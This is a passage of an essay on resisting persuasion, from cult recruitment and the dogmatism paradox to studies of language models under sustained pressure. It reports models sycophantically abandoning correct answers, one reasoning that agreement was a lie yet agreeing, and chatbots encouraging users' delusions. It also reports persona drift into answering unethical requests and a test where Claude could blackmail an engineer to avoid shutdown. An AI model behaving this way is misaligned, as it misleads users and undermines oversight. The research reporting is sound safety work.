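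Alexander says that ignoring an argument he cannot refute is correct under the rules of probability, and he is right if false claims are exactly as likely as true ones to come with such an argument. But he also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right. That does not follow, because someone who gave the claim a 1% chance before hearing the argument should still give it a 1% chance afterward, not zero.

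Even a ratio only slightly above 1 can add up over many independent arguments. At 1.1 each, 49 would take a recruit past 50%, and 100, or one every evening for a little over three months, would take them past 99%. But arguments from one group are not independent, so the recruit should not multiply their ratios. After a week or two, the recruit knows that the group has a large supply of good arguments, so another one is no surprise and should count for almost nothing.

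### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

In a 1972 lecture, the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to let people ignore all evidence against anything they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a driver who knows that her car is in the car park. Any evidence that the car is somewhere else supports a falsehood, so it is misleading, and she should ignore misleading evidence. By this reasoning, she should ignore both a reliable colleague who says he saw a car just like hers being towed away and a phone call from the towing company.

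Most philosophers accept Gilbert Harman's reply that new evidence can destroy knowledge. The driver knew where her car was before Doug spoke, but she may not know it afterwards, so she cannot use that knowledge to dismiss what he said. Beddor illustrates this with numbers in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*. If knowing something requires 95% confidence and she starts at 96%, strong evidence against it will take her below 95%.

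As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Harman's reply does not deal with evidence too weak to destroy knowledge. Yet weak evidence adds up. Three independent doubts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 against the belief, would take the driver from 96% to just under 95%. If she dismisses each doubt as too small to matter, she will stay at 96% however many she meets. A member who explains away one small disappointment a week could similarly keep faith in a leader for years.

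Kripke was more interested in a decision made in advance, which *Review of Philosophical Troubles* (Yablo 2013) compares to tying oneself to the mast. The driver might resolve today to disbelieve anything she hears tomorrow about her car, or to avoid her colleagues so that she hears nothing about it. Beddor argues that resolving to disbelieve is always irrational, because she would be planning to do something she knows will be irrational when she does it. Avoiding free information is usually irrational too, since people who use it well can expect it to improve their decisions.

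But avoiding information can be sensible for people who expect to use it badly. Beddor's example is a reader who avoids BuzzFeed because they know they believe too much of what they read there. Someone who knows they are easily swayed by a friendly crowd could refuse a weekend workshop for the same reason.

Beddor's argument is compatible with epistemic learned helplessness. A listener may think a claim has a 1% chance of being true, then hear an argument for it. If they judge that they would be equally likely to hear that argument whether the claim was true or false, they can stay at 1% and still have taken the evidence into account.

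*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) defends ignoring counter-evidence, but only for people who really know. An airport guard who knows that a passenger is carrying nothing dangerous has no safety reason to search him. Kripke himself later wrote that ignoring counter-evidence is sometimes rational. In practice, as the philosopher Michael Veber pointed out, people who adopt this as a rule will also apply it to things they only think they know.

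### Jeremy Fantl's defence of a closed mind

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl accepts the conclusion that Harman tried to avoid. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, summarizes the case he made in a 2018 book. He calls people open-minded about an argument if they are willing to become less confident when they have spent time on it, find every step compelling and can't see a flaw. He argues that people sometimes should not be open-minded in this sense:

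1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even when they cannot fault an argument against it.
2. When people know something, they should do whatever it gives them a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol should not drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

In a review of the book, Stoutenburg explains that the claim about knowledge depends on how surprising the evidence is. Two heads in a row are weak evidence that a coin is biased, because fair coins often land that way. Similarly, an amateur should expect some misleading arguments to seem flawless, so failing to find a flaw is only weak evidence that an argument is sound. According to Matheson's 2018 review, Fantl considers this attitude modest because it starts by admitting how easily one could miss a flaw.

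Finding no flaw in an argument is stronger evidence for an expert than for an amateur. Suppose, using invented percentages, that arguments for true claims seem flawless to 90% of both amateurs and experts, while arguments for false claims seem flawless to 90% of amateurs but only 10% of experts. An amateur who finds no flaw has learned nothing about whether the claim is true, because the likelihood ratio is 1. For an expert the ratio is 9, so one such argument would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to about 8%.

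Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that people can dismiss some arguments they cannot fault. If scientists paid by the tobacco industry write a clever article denying that smoking causes cancer, readers can still know that it does. But Ballantyne thinks they know this because they know what most experts have concluded and why these scientists may be biased. Fantl thinks people can rely on much less, and that it is sometimes enough for a claim simply to seem obvious.

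Ballantyne objects that people's sense of what is obvious becomes reliable through experience of the relevant facts, and amateurs lack that experience. He also points out that experts who found the same argument flawless would have to change their minds at least a little. Amateurs avoid having to do so only because they never did the work of becoming experts, which is a poor reason to stay confident.

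Fantl replies that amateurs can presume that an expert would find the flaw. He seems to be right, because an amateur's failure to find a flaw is weaker evidence that the argument is sound than an expert's failure would be. He accepts that amateurs may have to give way if they learn that an expert has looked and found nothing. Ballantyne's objection to relying on what seems obvious is harder to answer, because after a year of living together, members of a closed group may find it obvious that their critics are evil.

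Fantl's advice is for people who know they are right, but he doesn't offer a way to tell whether you know. He compares his advice to the rule that a gun is safe to shoot if it is empty. The rule is true, but a person who follows it can kill someone if they wrongly think the gun is empty.

### Leaving the question to experts

Alexander dealt with his own gullibility by trusting archaeologists. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, recommends something similar for public controversies. He argues that a person who can use only one of two instruments should choose one that is right 80% of the time over one that is right 60% of the time, even if the less reliable one is their own eyes. When experts agree, amateurs who weigh the arguments themselves will either reach the same answer, and gain nothing, or reach a different one that is probably wrong. Huemer advises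 amateurs to suspend judgment when experts disagree.

Amateurs could also combine the experts' view with their own. Suppose the odds on a claim start even, experts who are right 80% of the time accept it, and an amateur who is right 60% of the time rejects it. If their errors are independent, the chance that the claim is true is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 73%. The amateur should still side with the experts, but with slightly less confidence than the 80% their record alone would justify. Huemer thinks even this is risky, because people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. Grundmann goes further in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, suggesting that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking is partly to blame for conspiracy theories and distrust of experts.

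One objection to Huemer is that most philosophy professors recommend critical thinking, so an ordinary person who followed his advice to defer to experts would have to reject that advice. He answers that he is trying to persuade the professors, who cannot settle the question by deferring to themselves.

He makes exceptions for decisions in a person's own life, which no expert has studied, and for experts who seem more biased than ordinary people. Moving in with a religious group is one of these personal decisions, so his advice does not settle the question a recruit most needs to answer. Recruits can still rely on other people to answer parts of that question, such as whether former members got their savings back.

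### What the policy gets wrong

Epistemic learned helplessness leads people to reject arguments for true conclusions as well as false ones. If the stranger's teacher really could foresee disasters, the listener would still give the claim only a 1% chance. People who rejected every argument for a strange conclusion would have rejected the arguments for votes for women when that idea seemed strange. Alexander accepts this drawback. He says that only people who never develop the habit can discover that something basic is wrong and make others willing to consider it.

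Trusting respectable opinion can also go badly wrong. In a comment under the essay, a law student who had researched the history of eugenics said they had found very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilization. The US Supreme Court upheld a sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), with only Pierce Butler dissenting. Butler was a Catholic, and may already have held a conviction that arguments about the public good could not change. But he gave no reasons, so this is only a guess.

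Members of a closed group can use the same policy against critics. Ruth's leader had predicted his critics' accusations, the tactic Begby calls evidential preemption. She could say that former members are clever talkers whose arguments she can't judge, and remain 90% sure of him. But if she can't judge arguments about the leader, then to be consistent she should also discount the ones that first persuaded her, and go back to what she thought before she met the group.

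This reply does not help someone who grew up in the group, because they started out believing its doctrine. Such a person might instead do what Alexander did and read several rival prophets to see whether they are equally convincing.

The policy also gives no rule for choosing whom to trust. Alexander chose professors because they were prestigious, but he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work. Huemer defines experts as intelligent, well-informed people who have spent a long time on an issue, and members of a sect may think their leaders fit this description perfectly. The accuracy of the leaders' past predictions would be a better guide.

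### Accepting an argument without acting on it

Some of these problems are less serious if people separate what they believe from what they do. Alexander gives the example of Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth handing over one's wallet. He has never met anyone who lives by this argument, even though he has never heard a coherent refutation of it.

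How sure a person needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is true, *G* the good that an act would do if it is true, and *H* the harm if it is false. The act does more good than harm on average only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means that

*p* > *H* / (*G* + *H*)

Suppose reading a group's book would do one unit of harm if the group is wrong and nine units of good if it is right. Reading it is then worthwhile if the group has more than a 10% chance of being right. If giving the group one's house could do 99 times as much harm as good, the chance must be above 99%. A listener who puts the chance at 91% after hearing ten arguments should therefore read the book but not give away the house.

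Recruiters can exploit this calculation by promising more. If *G* is eternal life or the survival of humanity, almost any chance seems high enough, as in Pascal's Mugging. A fixed rule is harder to exploit because it does not depend on what the persuader says is at stake. A man who has decided never to let an argument persuade him to hurt anyone can admit that he cannot refute one, refuse to act on it, and keep thinking about it.

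Such a rule would also make him refuse in a rare case where violence really would prevent something worse. But it is narrower than a rule against all drastic acts, which would have kept the Freedom Summer volunteers at home.

People who accept a doctrine without acting on it may soon begin to act on it. In Lofland and Stark's study, daily contact with members turned most verbal converts, who professed the group's beliefs but did not act on them, into total converts, who did both. Someone who thinks a group may be right but has decided not to join therefore still has reason to stay out of any house its members share.

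Asking independent people helps a person accept true arguments without accepting every argument they cannot refute. In the example with invented percentages, an argument that seemed flawless to an amateur had a ratio of 1. If an expert also finds no flaw, the ratio rises to 9. The amateur has to choose the expert, since a recruiter could pick one who already agrees.

Time also helps, because it gives people a chance to find the rebuttals, as Alexander did with Velikovsky. Ballantyne suggests that being open-minded may just mean being committed to thinking further about an argument as new information arrives. On this view, a workshop guest can honestly say that she has an open mind and that she will not decide this weekend. A sound argument should still be sound next month, so she loses little by waiting unless the offer really expires. But she needs to spend some of that month away from the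 group, where she can hear the other side.

### Whether people who resist recruitment reason this way

There is little evidence that people who resist recruitment reason like this. Alexander relies mostly on anecdotes, such as one about responsible doctors who ignore exciting new studies until others have repeated and combined them. Fantl, Ballantyne and Huemer write about how people should reason, which may be very different from how they do.

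Some people reject a group without refuting its doctrine, as Lofland and Stark's married student and Galanter's late leavers did. Their ties to other people explain these decisions at least as well as any policy about which arguments to accept. Neither study reports that these people asked themselves whether a false doctrine could have sounded just as convincing.

Alexander's account of who is at risk also fits poorly with Barker's finding that the most persuadable guests were less likely to join and stay. To become a committed extremist, Alexander's engineer would have to accept one argument and then stop listening to other arguments.

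A researcher could test the idea by asking guests before a workshop what they would do if they heard an argument they couldn't answer, then recording who joined. People may not do what they predict, so an experiment would be better. The researcher could randomly assign half the participants to hear equally polished cases for two religions that contradict each other, then measure whether a third religion's case persuaded them less than it persuaded the other half.

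## Experiments on language models under sustained persuasion

Experiments on people are limited because a person can hear an argument for the first time only once. Language models don't have this limit, so a researcher can ask one the same question a hundred times, each time after a different conversation, and compare the answers.

### What a model's "belief" means

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and a conversation does not change them. The model's context, which is the text it works from when it writes each reply, grows as the conversation continues. A model can therefore answer a question one way at the start, another way forty messages later, and the first way again in a new conversation.

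Researchers can measure such changes without settling whether a model believes anything as a person does. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) count as a belief both the position a model states when asked and the action it chooses when each option implies a position. For example, a model's saying that it supports veganism would be a stated belief, and its choosing a vegan restaurant for a user would be behaviour. Belief drift is a change in either as text accumulates in the context.

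Persuading a language model to change one answer may have little effect on its other answers. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models persuade one another of false claims, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris, when he worked in Munich. The persuaded models repeated the false claim less often when the question was reworded, and their answers about similar subjects mostly stayed correct.

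### Drift after debating, reading and research

Geng and colleagues asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context with related text, and then asked the question again. In the debate task, two models took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to convince another. In the reading task, a model read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing, and in the research task it searched the web for such material.

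The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, with stated beliefs first and behaviour second.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
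| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

The persuasion column shows only the technique that had the largest effect on GPT-5, supplying relevant facts, out of five. Across all five, GPT-5 changed about 65% of its stated answers and Claude 4 Sonnet about 23%, so persuasion changed Claude's answers no more than debate did.

For debate and persuasion, the researchers used moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, and picked questions on which models from different companies often disagree. Many of these may have been close calls, where a model's answers vary even without persuasion. If a model picks the first of two options 55% of the time, two separate answers will differ about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%). This kind of variation can't produce an average above 50%, so GPT-5's 72.7% must reflect the conversation,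 but Claude 4 Sonnet's 24.9% could include a good deal of ordinary variation. The figures also don't measure how often a model would abandon an answer that all the other models give.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The models' stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversations grew longer. A short test of opinions alone would therefore miss some of the change in behaviour.

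Reading a text moved most models towards its politics. Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out leaning progressive. Blanking out the 200 sentences most closely related to the question did not consistently reduce the shift. Geng and colleagues infer that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. But an 80,000-word text has about 4,000 sentences if they average 20 words, so most of the author's case would have remained.

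Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

### What the first message does

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested models with DuET-PD, which uses multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and on safety. If a model answered correctly, it then received three messages in a row with arguments for a wrong answer. If it answered wrongly, the arguments were for the right one. After each message the researchers asked the question again, but left this check out of the conversation so that it could not influence later answers.

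The first misleading message caused most of the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine models, answered 56% of the academic questions correctly at first and 27% after three misleading messages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 37% to 1%. It also accepted 99% of the corrections, so it was adopting nearly any answer a user supplied. Repeating an answer persuaded the seven smaller models about as well as giving reasons for it.

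Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models with up to four misleading messages about yes-or-no questions. In the standard version of the test, GPT-4o-mini gave up a correct answer on about 28% of questions and Llama 3.2 3B on more than 96%. The first message accounted for 82.5% of Llama's changes.

In another version, the models had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at about 4.2 on average and fell with each round, whereas it stayed high when the model never changed its answer. The falling average could reflect a gradual loss of confidence, or sudden drops at different points in different conversations. If confidence collapses after the second message in one conversation and after the third in another, the average of the two will fall more gradually than either.

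Asking for the ratings lowered resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, and by about 19 percentage points on average for GPT-4o-mini. Huang and colleagues had expected asking to strengthen resistance, as stating an attitude can in people. Resistance mostly rose in Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, two of the weakest models. A developer who used such ratings as an early warning might therefore make the model easier to persuade.

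All the models in these two studies are now superseded.

### Gradual change or sudden switches

Tests of 2026 models give conflicting impressions of how quickly they give in to persuasion. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions and then pushed a particular answer three times. ("Sycophancy" means a model's excessive agreement with its user.) Of the concessions that lasted to the end, 84% first appeared after the first push, 9% after the second and 7% after the third. Many concerned personal choices with no correct answer, where the models endorsed the user's plan in 77% of conversations. On facts that were easy to check, they gave in only 1.3% of the time.

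*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used much longer conversations, of up to 25 turns. One model played a mistaken user who never backed down and answered each reply with a new objection. The table shows how often the other model had "collapsed", meaning that it asserted the user's false claim as true. The figures for facts include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model did not give the correct position even at the start.

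| Model | False facts, by turn 5 | False facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Claude Sonnet 5 also judged which replies counted as collapses, including its own. A human who checked 100 replies agreed with it on 88.

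A test that stops after five turns clearly misses many failures. But the rising totals do not show that the pressure wore the models down. A model with a constant 5% chance of giving in at each turn would have given in by turn 25 in 72% of conversations (1 − 0.95²⁵). If pressure accumulated, the conversations that were still going should have become more likely to end in collapse. For Claude Sonnet 5 on false facts, the opposite happened:

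| Turns | Share of remaining conversations that collapsed |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 42% |
| 6–10 | 34% |
| 11–15 | 21% |
| 16–20 | 7% |
| 21–25 | 7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception early on. It collapsed in 51% of conversations in the first five turns and in 86% of the remaining conversations in the next five. Persuasion may still have gradually weakened the models' resistance where collapse rates fell, because conversations about the least secure claims end first, just as uninterested guests were probably the first to leave the Unification Church's workshops. More directly, Tang and colleagues observed that a weakening in a model's replies did not reliably predict its collapse.

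Models sometimes change their answers only after several turns. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, made correct medical decisions and then faced the same pressure for ten turns. Its first change typically came around the fourth to sixth turn. Plain disagreement changed the most decisions (22.7%), but usually only briefly. Naming a particular wrong answer changed fewer decisions, but those changes lasted longer. Wording can therefore affect how persuasion appears to unfold. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that each existing test holds constant the number of turns, the wording, and whether the user names an answer, so two tests can produce different results without either being wrong.

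Opposition from a group also made some models switch suddenly. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), the more capable models kept their position on moral questions when two of the three others opposed them. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max gave way only when all three opposed them. Less capable models shifted roughly in proportion to the opposition. Three of the five models were most confident when exactly one of the others agreed with them. This resembles Asch's experiments, in which having one ally helped the men a great deal.

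This evidence suggests that the stronger models mostly switch abruptly, and that a longer conversation gives them more chances to switch. The same may be true of the behaviour that Geng and colleagues measured, since the share of changed choices can grow even if no single choice changes gradually.

### Agreement without a change of reasoning

Some models write out reasoning before they reply. Tang and colleagues examined this reasoning in four models at the point when they gave in to the user. It still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of claim. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, and still firmly maintained this at turn 9. At turn 12 it agreed with the user, although its reasoning described agreement as a lie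 and included a plan to add a correction, which the reply left out.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models were pleasing the user, much as many prisoners in China complied without converting. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found evidence to the contrary in a different experiment, reported in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They told four 2026 models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. The models followed the same claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, and increasingly often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved.

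Shapira and colleagues think that models treat any claim in their context as evidence and give too much weight to a user's unsupported word. Both explanations could be right in different situations. Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with at most one challenge, whereas Tang and colleagues staged long arguments with someone who kept pressing. A model's written reasoning also does not fully show what produced its reply, so a correct statement in that reasoning does not prove that the model was insincere.

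### Reasoning as a defence

Step-by-step reasoning makes models somewhat harder to mislead. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), models that reasoned this way switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 3 percentage points less often, or about 10 points less often when the message included the persuader's own reasoning.

Yang and colleagues found a larger effect in two 2026 models. On the harder logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the user's wrong answer in 19% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%, but neither did with maximum reasoning, probably because they could now solve the puzzles. The share of puzzles Luna solved before any pressure rose from 24% to 98%. Across all eight models without reasoning, the concession rate was 35.5% on puzzles they could not solve and 3.5% on those they could. The results with maximum reasoning leave out some of the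 largest puzzles, because Claude's reasoning on them exceeded the length limit.

Reasoning helps less reliably when a question has no answer to check. Luna endorsed users' personal choices about 90% of the time with or without reasoning, though Claude's rate fell from 44% to 25% with it. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a version of the small model Olmo 3 that reasons before replying gave in on stereotypes more often than the ordinary version (62% compared with 44%).

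Longer messages can also be more persuasive to models, even when the added text is meaningless. Zhao and colleagues found that a persuader succeeded 46% of the time without showing its reasoning, 66% when it showed its reasoning, and 62% when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the reasoning.

### Training on past failures

Huang and colleagues also trained each of their six models on 400 cases in which persuasion had worked, then tested it on 100 others. GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60% to 98.6%, and Mistral 7B's from 36% to 79%. Both Llama models stayed below 14%. GPT-4o-mini's result is not quite comparable with the others, because it was trained through OpenAI's service and they were trained with a different method.

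A plain instruction to keep correct answers did nearly as well for GPT-4o-mini, at 95%. For the larger Llama model, the instruction did much better than the training, at 39% compared with 14%.

Every message in this experiment argued for a wrong answer. A model that ignored everything its users told it would have scored 100%.

### Why resistance alone is a poor target

Tan and colleagues showed that training a model only to resist persuasion can make it less likely to accept good corrections. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B by rewarding it only for rejecting misleading arguments, and another by also rewarding it for accepting good corrections.

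| Training | Safety questions: misled | Safety questions: corrected | Academic questions: misled | Academic questions: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Resistance only | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Both | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion made it almost impossible to mislead about safety or to correct. Training it on both misleading arguments and valid corrections worked well for safety questions, but the model still gave up most of its right answers on academic questions. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) had reported that resistance training alone leaves a model unable to accept good corrections.

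Which version is better depends on how often the people who challenge the model are right. Let *q* be the share of challenges that are right, *c* the share of good corrections the model accepts, and *m* the share of misleading arguments that succeed. After a challenge, the model's answer is correct with probability

*q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *m*)

With the safety figures, the balanced version ends up with more correct answers than the stubborn one if *q*, how often users are right, is above about 16%. With the academic figures, the threshold is about 47%. A developer who expects mostly hostile users could therefore reasonably prefer the stubborn version, though this would also lock in its existing mistakes.

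Newer studies suggest that resisting pressure and responding to evidence are hard to separate. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that training four small models to resist pressure often made them worse at using real evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often after this training, but corrected itself 54 points less often when it received a relevant reference note. Training on both goals together removed the conflict in some cases but not all. Both behaviours involved many of the same internal components, which may explain why changing one tends to change the other.

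The conflict also appears in much larger models. Shapira and colleagues used questions that a model had answered correctly and others it had got wrong, and suggested the opposite answer each time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Some of Opus 5's refusals were right, since half of the suggestions were false. But the source's reliability made a difference of only 6 points to Opus 5, compared with 20 points to Sonnet 5, so much of Opus 5's apparent resistance was a general reluctance to change its answer. A test of resistance alone would miss this and rate Opus 5 far better. Instructions to be less sycophantic made the models less likely to adopt suggestions from both the user and the reliable source.

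*FIGS* (2026) tested some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In its tests, an instruction to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic, but also made seven of them more likely to be cold or paternalistic towards the user, often severely. Tests that count only how often a model gives in would record this as an improvement. The *BeliefShift* test (2026) scores changes that follow from evidence separately from drift under conversational pressure.

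## Whether human protections have counterparts in AI systems

Laboratory tests of belief drift use staged arguments that last a few dozen turns at most, but some people exchange tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over months. Journalists have reported that some of them developed delusions that the chatbot encouraged, and researchers have since obtained some of the chat logs.

### Delusions in real chat logs

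*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people, one of whom died by suicide. The logs came from a survey about harm from chatbots, a support group called the Human Line Project, and people referred by journalists who had investigated their stories. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample cannot show how often chatbots encourage delusions or whether ordinary users receive as much flattery.

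A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched those of human raters on 78% of a sample. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. The chatbots gave the user or the conversation grand significance in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. After messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. People who were already attached to the chatbot would also have stayed longer, so this does not show that romance kept people talking.

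Someone with a delusion may bring it to whatever technology is at hand, so an encouraging reply does not prove that the chatbot changed anything. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines the order of events in what appear to be the same logs. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later ones will be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn. The model fitted the logs clearly better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user.

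| Influence | Turns until it halves | Average effect on the odds of delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded quickly. If an influence fades at a rate λ per turn, an unbroken run of delusional messages has 1 / (1 − e^−λ) times the influence of the latest message alone. This multiple is only 1.3 for the user's influence on the chatbot (λ = 1.51), but 4.2 for the chatbot's influence on itself (λ = 0.27). Users mostly set off the sharp rises in delusional messages, and the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages sustained them.

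Timing is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment, but an experiment would be unethical here. A conversation about a secret theory of physics will probably stay on that subject for a while, and that alone would make one delusional message predict the next.

Most of the chats in the logs were with GPT-4o, an older model, but newer models have the same problem. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of those spirals.

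### Drift away from the usual character

Many chatbots in the logs stopped sounding like assistants and spoke as lovers or awakened minds. Researchers use the term "persona drift" for a model's gradual move away from its intended character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work that found persona drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself.

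In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, while it answered normally and while it played up to 275 characters, including consultants and ghosts. They then used the difference between the average activations in the two conditions as a scale for measuring how close a model is to its usual persona.

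Other models then played the user in sets of 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed near their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In a separate case study, a user who thought Qwen was becoming conscious mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," and added that a relative could not see what the user saw. Members of an echo chamber similarly learn to discount outsiders.

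The drift was often easy to reverse. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the scale, which suggests that the model's earlier position mattered less. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered every unethical question. After several ordinary practical questions, which would not undo a person's conversion, it returned to its usual range and then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

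The users were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable even at the time. A model's distance from its usual character is also only a rough guide to how harmful its answers will be. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from their usual character, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Rules settled before the argument

The nearest counterpart to a prior commitment in a language model is training towards a written standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior".

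Most of the constitution gives reasons and leaves Claude to weigh them, but a few rules are absolute, including one against helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should stay firm against any seemingly compelling argument for breaking one of these rules, even an argument it thought of itself. It can admit that the argument is interesting or plausible and still refuse. A person can follow the same policy by deciding never to let an argument persuade them to hurt anyone.

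An AI model's commitment is more secure than a person's in one respect, because an argument, however long, doesn't change what training put into the weights. In the terms of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the starting opinion never disappears. However, the laboratory results suggest that it often has too little influence when the context is very long.

A persuader can also try again without limit. A person who resists a recruiter remembers the attempt, but a model that keeps no memory between conversations has no record of earlier attempts. If an approach has a 1% chance of getting a model to break a rule, the chance of at least one success is 63% over 100 separate conversations (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and more than 99% over 500. The persuader can improve the approach after each failure, while the model stays the same unless its developer notices the attempts and responds.

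Lu and colleagues tested a more mechanical kind of commitment in Qwen and Llama. Whenever a model's activations fell below a set level on their scale, the researchers raised the activations back to that level. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% when users asked the model to play a harmful character, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with this method, Qwen hedged instead of encouraging the user. But the method only holds a model to its usual character, so it would help little if that character already agreed with users too readily.

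### Whether understood reasons carry over

McGuire's students were easy to argue out of beliefs they had never had to defend. A model trained only on examples of a rule being obeyed may be similarly vulnerable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without reasons. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

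| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of declining in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice differed most from the tests, because the user rather than the AI had to decide what to do. Yet training on it worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas resembling the tests, and used one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered most. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

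These dilemmas did not include an opponent who kept arguing, so the results are weak evidence about sustained persuasion. Less reassuringly, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name, which suggests that its commitments were partly tied to the character called Claude. A model that drifts out of character might therefore lose some of them.

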